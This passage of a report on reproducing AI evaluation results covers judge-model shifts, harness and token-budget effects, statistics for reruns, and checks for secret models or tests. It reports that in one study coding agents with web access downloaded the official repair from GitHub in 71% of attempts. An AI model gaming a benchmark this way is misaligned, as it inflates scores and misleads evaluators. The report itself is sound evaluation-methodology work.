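Even small changes in formatting can affect scores. When Xue and colleagues replaced the markers around the code in MBPP with a more common style, one of their smallest models gained 6.2 points, while most of the larger models' scores changed by 2 points or less. Older models could be far more sensitive. Biderman and colleagues found that Mistral-7B's score differed by 22 points between two layouts of the same science questions. They also cite a comparison in which three independent versions of MMLU ranked the same models in different orders.

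### Judge models

When a judge model grades the answers, changing the judge can change the score even if every answer stays the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive judges on four sets of judgements. Replacing the smallest judge with the next size up clearly improved accuracy, but no other step to the next size or release gave a reliable gain. An outside party that uses a newer judge may therefore get a different score that is no more accurate.

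In Sunkavalli's study, all five version changes moved the average mark, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. The strictest and most lenient of the 12 models differed by 219 points, even though they agreed about equally well with human markers on which essays were better. Asking the same model several times made its marks more stable but not more accurate.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that a new judge can fail in ways an average doesn't reveal. The study had old and new versions of three LLM judges score research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations, which an evaluator can largely correct by adjusting the scores. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, but its scores no longer separated good proposals from bad, and no adjustment could recover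 the ranking. The new Gemma judge was stricter on a small set of test proposals, but on the wider collection the shift was too small to distinguish from zero.

Rewording the judge's instructions can also change the score. *JudgeSense* (2026) shows that rewording changes verdicts more often than asking the same question twice does, especially when the judge gives a rating instead of choosing between two answers.

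An outsider can separate the judge's effect on the score from the model's by grading the authors' saved answers with her own judge. If their 72% becomes 67%, the change of judge caused the difference, and she has found this without running the model.

### Harness, tools and budget

In an October 2026 study, Liu and Han compared changing the harness with rerunning the same one. They tested seven models with three widely used harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Changing the model altered 26%. Average scores moved less because gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

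Forty-five tasks are too few to rule out a real effect, since even a 13-point difference would show up only about half the time. But on 447 tasks, Liu and Han showed that 8 of 12 differences between harnesses were no larger than 5 points.

There were exceptions in both directions. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. When the model's reply reached the length limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode didn't. Thirty-four of OpenCode's attempts ended at that limit, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent.

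Small models can depend more on the harness. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested six versions of Qwen3-8B, which on average solved 2.1% of tasks with one harness and 9.3% with another. That gap of about 7 points was far larger than any gain from further training.

The tools inside a harness can matter more than its design. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents could use the web, and in 71% of attempts the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official repair from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off web access, so an outsider who left it on would be measuring something else. They also cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

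Finally, the outside party may use a different token budget, which can change the score. OpenAI reports that in UK AISI's tests on simulated computer networks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the budget was raised from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

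A low token limit stops long tasks first. On one simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with less than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low limit can hide progress. AISI therefore recommends plotting scores against token budget. But a larger budget doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a test of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, probably because agents gain most when they can check their own work, such as by running a program.

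### Why the small gaps and the large ones fit together

Changing a whole harness can matter no more than a rerun, while changing one number in its settings can improve results by 59%. This is partly because some of these figures are typical and others are extreme. The median gap was 2 points, but two gaps were 13 points, and 59% was the largest improvement in the UK tests.

The studies also held different things fixed. Liu and Han gave all three harnesses the same step limit and no web access, and they used harnesses that many people had already debugged. UK AISI deliberately varied the budget tenfold. Liu and Han's results are not evidence that a harness with a tenth of the budget would have scored as well as the others.

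Many of the large gaps arose because something stopped the model before it had finished or failed to recognise its output. OpenCode abandoned replies that hit the length limit, low budgets ended long attacks, and the two HumanEval scores for Dream-7B came from different ways of ending and cleaning its replies. An outsider who finds a large gap should therefore start by counting the attempts that ended at a limit and the replies that the scorer couldn't read. Epoch AI's explanations for its low o3 score on FrontierMath also included harness and budget.

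### An example with 200 tasks

Suppose the hospital's team now tests an agent on 200 pharmacy tasks, such as finding a duplicate prescription in a mock patient's record. The agent always solves 120 of them, never solves 40, and has a 60% chance of solving each of the remaining 40. Its expected score is (120 + 40 × 0.6) / 200, or 72%.

Only the results of the 40 uncertain tasks can change from one run to the next. Each has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the number of tasks solved has a variance of 40 × 0.24 = 9.6. The standard deviation is √9.6, about 3.1 tasks or 1.5 percentage points. The difference between two runs' scores has twice the variance, so its standard deviation is √19.2, about 4.4 tasks or 2.2 points.

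The team publishes 72% from one run, and a technician at another hospital gets 67%. The gap is 10 tasks, or about 2.3 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time, so her set-up probably differs from the team's.

The usual standard-error formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), would have hidden this because it treats each set of tasks as a fresh sample, as if the technician might have drawn a harder batch. She used the same 200 tasks as the team, so a harder batch can't explain the gap. The formula gives a standard error of 3.2 points for the team's score and 3.3 for hers, which combine to 4.6 points for the gap and make a 5-point difference look like noise.

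Nobody knows the true probabilities, but the team can estimate the noise by running its own test twice and counting the tasks that pass in one run and fail in the other. The square root of that count is roughly the standard deviation of the gap, in tasks. In this example about 19 tasks would change result, so the standard deviation is about √19, or 4.4 tasks.

Now suppose each side runs the test five times and the averages are still 72% and 67%. Averaging five runs divides the variance by five, so the standard error of the gap falls from 2.2 points to 1.0. The gap is about five standard errors, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

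| How the error is calculated | Standard error of the gap, one run each | Standard error of the gap, five runs each |
|---|---|---|
| For these 200 tasks | 2.2 points | 1.0 points |
| As if each side had drawn its own 200 tasks | 4.6 points | 4.2 points |

Extra runs do little to reduce the uncertainty in the bottom row because most of it comes from which tasks are in the test, so reducing it much would require more tasks.

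### What NIST AI 800-3 adds

Both ways of calculating the error are right for some purpose. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions of that kind that someone might have asked. The technician is checking benchmark accuracy. A hospital that wants to know how the agent will handle next month's patients needs generalized accuracy and should use the wider error bars.

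Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes their publication, the usual formula gives margins of error that are too wide for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the fixed test) but valid for generalized accuracy (accuracy on questions of that kind in general). Two models may therefore differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second. Keller and colleagues don't tell evaluators which measure to choose, but want them to state which one they used.

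They also recommend the generalized linear mixed model, a statistical model that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. It often gives narrower margins of error but requires more assumptions about the data. Its difficulty estimates can also help identify questions that may be faulty.

Variation in the results has two parts, differences between tasks and inconsistency on the same task. In the pharmacy test, the total variance per task is 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.202. Differences between tasks account for 0.154 of this and inconsistency for 0.048, and only the inconsistency makes a rerun come out differently. In a real case from NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic puzzles, but their answers to any one word problem were more consistent. A rerun of the logic puzzles would therefore probably vary more.

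### When to call a result reproduced

It isn't enough to rerun a test and find no statistically significant difference. A technician who ran ten of the 200 tasks once would almost never find one, however badly she had set up the harness. She has to show that any difference is small, which leads to a rule in four parts:

1. Before the rerun, the two sides write down the claim, the set-up and a tolerance, meaning the largest gap that wouldn't matter.
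2. Each side runs the whole test several times, and they agree on the number in advance.
3. They calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap between their averages. If all of it lies within the tolerance, the score passes. If all of it lies outside, the score fails. Otherwise the result is undecided.
4. They compare the results task by task, and don't declare a reproduction until they have explained any task that one side always solves and the other never does.

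The tolerance should depend on how people will use the result. If the authors claim that their agent beats a rival by 4 points, a tolerance of 5 points would accept a rerun in which the whole lead disappears. For the pharmacy agent, suppose the two sides choose 3 points.

With one run each, the 90% interval extends 1.645 × 2.2, or about 3.6 points, on either side of the gap. That is more than the tolerance, so the score couldn't pass even if both sides got exactly 72%. With five runs each, the interval extends 1.6 points on either side, and any gap below 1.4 points passes. Two equivalent set-ups would then have about an 84% chance of passing.

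The technician's gap of 5 points gives an interval of 1.4 to 8.6 after one run each. She has good reason to suspect a real difference but can't yet say that it exceeds 3 points, so the result is undecided. If the gap is still 5 points after five runs each, the interval is 3.4 to 6.6 and the score has failed. When a result is undecided, the two sides can add more runs, but they should set a maximum at the start, because stopping as soon as the score passes gives it extra chances to pass by luck.

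Repeated runs also protect against false positives. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks with each of their three harnesses. In the first run, the scores were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. When they combined the two runs, no difference between harnesses was significant.

Comparing results task by task can reveal the cause. Suppose the technician's agent fails the same ten tasks in all five of her runs, while the team's agent always solves them. This would almost never happen by chance. A task with a 60% chance of success has about a 0.16% chance of passing all five times for one side and failing all five for the other. Even if all 200 tasks had a 50% chance of success, there would be fewer than one such reversal on average. She reads the ten transcripts and finds that each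 task needs a drug database that her hospital's firewall blocks. Once she fixes that, her expected score is 72% again.

The same comparison also catches the problem that the Princeton researchers raised, of two runs with matching averages that fail on different tasks.

Stricter tolerances require more runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median spread they observed, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. A team that can do only two runs on each side of the pharmacy test could set a tolerance of 5 points and state it in its report. Equivalent set-ups would meet that tolerance almost nine times in ten.

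## How can a result be checked when the model or the tests cannot be published?

The technician could rerun the pharmacy test because she had its tasks and could use the same agent. Many evaluators can't give outsiders both, usually for one of three reasons, and what outsiders lack depends on the reason.

One reason a model can't be published is that it is a trade secret. Its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its answers, can cost tens of millions of dollars to produce. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) cites $40 million for GPT-4. If the company sells access to the model, outsiders can still question it, but they have to take the company's word for which model is answering. If the model is unreleased or retired, they can't collect new answers.

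Some evaluators keep their test questions private so that developers can't train models on them. This also prevents outsiders from rerunning the test, checking the answer key for mistakes or judging whether the questions resemble real work.

Other material is too dangerous to publish. A test of whether a model can help make a nerve agent may contain correct instructions for making one, and a list of successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) shows readers how to misuse the model. The evaluator may therefore withhold the questions, the transcripts and part of the method from outsiders. Evaluators can publish ordinary questions after retiring a test, but instructions for making a nerve agent will still be dangerous.

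### Publishing logs or a sample

If only the weights are secret, the evaluator can publish the questions, the full transcripts and the scores. Anyone can then rescore the answers and check the transcripts for signs of cheating. But readers still have to trust that the transcripts came from the named model, that nobody edited them, and that the evaluator didn't run the test many times and publish only the best run.

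Keeping test questions secret limits what can be published, but readers can still make some checks. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models on calculations that hospital physicists make, such as how long a radiation beam should stay on. The 1,200 test questions are secret, but Nusrat released each model's result on each question it faced, with a scrambled identifier in place of the question. A reader can recompute the averages and see whether two models failed the same question without learning what the question was.

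*GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) is a privacy test for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its organisers release only average scores for the private part of the test because the screenshots contain private material. They tie each run to fixed versions of the data, code, prompts and judge model, which makes the run easier to audit later, but the public still cannot rescore it.

An evaluator can also publish a few of the secret questions to show their quality. This is weak evidence if the evaluator picks which ones to publish, because it can leave out the bad ones.

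### Committing to the tests in advance

A hash is a checksum that nobody can feasibly forge: it is practically impossible to make a second file with the same one.

Suppose the hospital's team has 1,000 secret questions. On 1 March, it publishes a separate hash for each one, computed from the question, its answer and a long random number called a salt. Without the salt, an outsider could guess the wording, hash each guess and see which one matched. The team tests the model in April, then reveals question 17, its answer and its salt in June. Anyone can hash the three and check that the result matches the hash from 1 March. A match shows that the question and answer have not changed since before the test.

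The stranger now knows that nobody changed question 17 or its answer after seeing the model's score. She doesn't know whether the answer is right, whether the model was ever given the question, or whether anyone leaked it beforehand. Nusrat published a commitment of this kind covering all 1,200 test questions, along with hashes of the software used to word and grade them.

A commitment also makes it possible to draw an honest sample. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, describe a protocol called NoCherry:

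1. The owner of the test hashes every question with its own salt and registers the list with several independent servers.
2. A public network that emits a fresh random number every three seconds produces one that nobody could have known when the owner registered the list.
3. That number determines which questions the owner must reveal.
4. Anyone can check that the owner revealed exactly those questions and that they match the hashes. A missing question counts as a failure.

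If the owner reveals 10% of the questions, the sample will include at least one bad question more than 99% of the time if there are 50 of them, but only 10% of the time if there is just one. Committing to 100,000 items takes only 200 milliseconds.

The owner could try to cheat by preparing several commitments and showing only the most favorable one. If ten of 1,000 questions are bad, a single draw misses all ten 35% of the time, but an owner who can choose among five draws has an 88% chance of finding one that does. To prevent this, the auditor in NoCherry fixes the commitment's name in advance and checks with the servers what the owner registered under it. This works as long as at least one of the required servers is honest.

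Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge that a sample shows the quality of the committed questions but can't show that the owner left nothing out. The check also depends on someone recognising the bad questions in the sample. Each public sample also uses up part of the test, since developers can train on whatever the owner reveals.

### NIST's blind tests

The owner of a secret test can give it to a body that outsiders already trust, instead of proving claims about the test to them directly. NIST (2026) launched such a programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs the tests as a neutral third party. Participation is voluntary and open to anyone who accepts the rules.

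Data providers submit an original dataset that nobody else can obtain and a task to perform on it, and in return they get careful measurements of how well leading models do. Model providers submit models and learn how those models compare with others on the same data. In its *AITE FAQ*, NIST promises to protect the submitted data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material that isn't classified.

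NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. It plans four phases, growing from a handful of tests to hundreds, with the whole process automated. In the early phases, it chooses datasets by how easy they are to add and how much they would contribute.

According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first three tasks are for models that read both images and text. The *AITE Overview* gives their sizes and measures, and *AITE Test Results* gives the scores in the last column, where lower is better.

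| Subject | What the model must do | Trials | Measure | Example model's score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons | Judge whether a chart shows one dot, two or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Human genome | Decide whether a set of genetic variants was identified correctly | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.56 (0.55 to 0.57) |
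| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | Weighted cost of misses and false alarms | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) |

When testing opened in August 2026, the results page listed only one model, an open-source one that NIST calls "Example Model 1". On the genome task, it did slightly worse than tossing a coin, which would give an average error rate of 0.5.

NIST keeps the datasets private, but for each model it publishes the name, the submitting organisation, which dataset was used, the task, the measure, the score and its uncertainty. It also publishes a plan for each test and promises a general analysis at least once a year. NIST says it posts results for every submitted system, so a developer that enters 27 versions should see all 27 scores published, unlike on Chatbot Arena.

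AITE has two advantages over a public harness: it protects the test from being used in training, and its operator has no model to sell. But outsiders can't rerun it, so they can't find a wrong answer in the key or notice that the software cuts long replies short, as they could with a public harness. They have to trust NIST and the data provider to do those checks. NIST could reduce that reliance by letting a second body repeat some of the tests and by releasing datasets when it retires them.

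NIST also warns that scores on these tasks may not predict performance on new ones, because there are so few datasets so far, and that a score is not an endorsement. A hospital would learn little from the genome test about how well a model gives drug advice, but it could submit its own questions and get an independent measurement without running anything itself.

Testing a model on its developer's servers exposes a secret test, because the developer receives every question. *GUIGuard-Bench* therefore runs its private set only if the model's operator guarantees either not to keep the data or to restrict its use. Nusrat also sends secret questions to the companies that run the models, but a program generates them from a secret key, so a new key would produce a fresh test if the old one leaked. NIST can avoid the problem when it runs a model on its own machines.

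### A second evaluator inside the company

If a company won't let a model leave its premises, a second team of evaluators can go there and repeat the first team's run. The company records a hash of the weights that the first team tested. The second team checks that the weights match the hash, installs the harness from a clean checkout on the company's machines, runs the test and publishes its own score.

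A close match between the two teams' scores makes a clerical error or an invented number unlikely. The test itself could still be flawed, so the second team should add some questions of its own. Both teams have to trust that the company's machines run the weights they were shown and that the company will later release the same model. This approach also works for evidence other than scores, such as the material that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

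Brundage and colleagues rank audits in four assurance levels by how much the auditors rely on the company's word. They describe the lowest level as the best of current practice. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible for now. So a second evaluator mainly protects readers from the first evaluator's mistakes and bias, and offers less protection against a company determined to mislead both evaluators.

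One proposal is to let only some of the auditors read the most sensitive documents, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted one. The proposal also includes having an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share. That seems riskier, because someone would have to check the summary against the material.

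### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to test a secret model on secret questions when neither side trusts the other:

1. An auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. The sealed area starts up from published software. The hardware signs a statement of what it has loaded, with a key that nobody can extract.
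3. The developer and the auditor check the statement. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test.
4. The test runs and produces one overall result. The hardware signs it together with hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and the signed record goes into a public log.
5. When a customer later uses the model on similar hardware, she can check that its hash matches the one in the log.

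This shows that a particular test gave a particular result on a particular model. It also lets the customer confirm that she is using the model that passed, which a second evaluator can't do for her. It doesn't show that the questions were good, and outsiders don't see the individual answers.

Everyone must also trust the hardware's maker, which was Amazon in the prototype, and researchers have found several ways to attack such hardware. The parties could repeat the test on hardware from different makers and decide which result to believe. That would make a result harder to fake but a leak more likely, since a successful attack on any one chip could expose both the model and the questions.

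The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit in the available memory. The secure version cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a GPU. It therefore cost about 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor, as Schnabl and colleagues report, and about 48 times as much as the GPU. They give the GPU figure as 21.7, but by their prices that is the ratio of the ordinary processor's cost to the GPU's.

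Suppose the hospital's 1,000 questions use 500 tokens each. At the prototype's speed of 1.84 tokens a second, the test would take about three days and cost $29, compared with 41 minutes and 60 cents on the GPU. Three days is tolerable for a yearly audit. The compression is a bigger problem, because the secure version scored 51.4% on MMLU and the uncompressed model on the GPU scored 58.9%. The researchers expect secure GPUs to run the uncompressed model and cut the overhead to about five times. At the time, though, a secure run couldn't use several GPUs at once, which the largest models require.

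### Cryptographic proofs

A mathematical proof can replace the trusted chip. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes a version in which a company first publishes a commitment to its model's weights. An auditor then sends a question and gets back an answer with a proof attached. By checking the proof against the commitment, the auditor learns that those weights produced that answer, but learns nothing else about the weights. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.

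The company's software turns the model's calculation into statements about polynomials, and the auditor checks them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If the auditor picks one of *p* possible points at random, the chance that a false statement passes is at most *d*/*p*, which is negligible when *p* is much larger than *d*. The auditor therefore doesn't have to repeat the whole calculation.

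Such a proof covers only the model's calculation. The auditor still needs a good test and a fair scoring rule. To know that the company is still using the same weights, a customer needs a proof with each of her own answers. Wang points out that the company sees the questions, so the method can keep the model secret but not the test.

Producing a proof takes far more computing than producing the answer. Sanjaya and colleagues timed an existing system, zkGPT, on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The system took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens, while the model took less than a tenth of a second to produce its response. They made the proof up to 6.84 times faster by splitting it into parts that run in parallel. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that another system took 388 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model. The same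 paper offers a method that takes milliseconds but gives a weaker guarantee, because its proof covers only the neurons along a path through the model instead of the whole calculation.

Proofs are quickly getting faster. *Sable* (November 2026) reports proofs for Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters, at 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token. At that rate, proving the hospital's 500,000 tokens would take between two and three and a half hours on one GPU. This is 40 to 64 times faster than an earlier system on a smaller model, partly because of a better GPU. But *Sable* doesn't yet hide the weights, and hiding them is the main reason a company would want such a proof. *Sable* also compares its results with those of FlashProve, which does hide the weights and proves a much larger model in a similar time for each parameter the model uses.

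Researchers have tried even larger models, but less completely. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a single run on Llama-2-70B that proved only a sample of the model's layers. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies a full proof system to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, but describes the work as computationally intensive on ordinary processors.

These systems prove individual answers. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closer to proving a score, by showing that secret weights reach a claimed value on public text. It reports that generating a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds, plus the time to commit to the weights, and that checking one takes less than half a second. Its models have about a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model in the earlier systems it uses for comparison. The timings come from synthetic inputs, so they don't show that the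 method is ready for use in exams.

*Beyond Training* (September 2026) reviewed four vendors, found that none sold such proofs, and rated the technology as still needing research and development. Given the November results, that rating looks a little pessimistic. Proving every answer to every customer would still be expensive, but an occasional audit of a medium-sized model now seems affordable.

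### How much should evaluators withhold?

Canada's AI safety institute argues for selective disclosure in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published on the website of ISED, the country's industry department. It says evaluators should share as much as possible by default. At a minimum, they should state the test's purpose and method, the model and its settings, the result's uncertainty and limits, and any conflicts of interest. They may withhold hazardous datasets, jailbreak methods and questions that developers could train on.

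Evaluators should decide what to withhold based on who is asking. The public should get enough to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as government institutes, can see more under suitable controls, and developers may need full details of a weakness to fix it. For a hazardous dataset, ISED recommends publishing how the evaluators built and validated it, perhaps with invented examples.

The institute also wants evaluators to keep a large share of ordinary test questions secret, because developers can generate similar training material even from a published portion. It says impartial third parties are well placed to hold the secret questions.

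The best argument for fuller openness is that keeping test questions secret also hides their mistakes. After testing the models, Nusrat read the official report behind some questions on radiation shielding and found that the questions misstated one of its rules and left another point open. Of the nine answers marked wrong for the four best models, four had followed the official report. Nusrat also cites an audit of another medical benchmark, MedCalc-Bench, in which reviewers flagged 27.3% of the test questions as probably having wrong answers, which they could do because that benchmark is public. If a secret benchmark had as many errors, people could go on using it to rank models for years.

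The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". Selective disclosure requires some of that faith, because readers can't check whether the trusted body does its job well.

Evaluators can answer much of this objection for ordinary questions by publishing the questions when they retire the test. Nusrat goes further by publishing the program that writes the questions and computes the answers, and keeping only the key secret. Anyone can check the program for mistakes, and a model that learns to solve every question the program produces has learned the calculations. This method doesn't work for questions that experts write by hand. The Canadian position is stronger for hazardous material, because finding a few more errors doesn't justify publishing instructions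 for a weapon.

Neither position justifies routinely keeping the rules of a test secret. NIST hides AITE's data but publishes its tasks and measures. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to hand over key documents about its separate voluntary framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. Some of those documents may contain hazardous information, but a list of who tests what, and when, would not help anyone build a weapon.

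### Choosing a check

An evaluator should start with logs and hashes, which take almost no effort, but she has to publish the hashes before the run and save the logs during it.

| What must stay private | Best available check | What readers still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The weights of a model on sale | Publish the questions, harness and logs, and let outsiders rerun the test | That the company hasn't changed the model |
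| The weights of an unreleased or retired model | Publish the logs, and have a second evaluator repeat the run inside the company | That the company gave both evaluators the right model |
| Questions a program can generate | Publish the program, commit to the secret key and score models on request | That the key hasn't leaked |
| Questions experts wrote by hand | Commit to hashes, have a trusted body run the test and reveal a random sample | That the body ran the test properly |
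| Hazardous questions or answers | Have a government institute run the test, and let a second cleared team inspect a random sample | The judgement of both teams |
| Both the weights and the questions | Use secure hardware if the model fits, or a trusted body that holds both | The hardware's maker, or the trusted body |
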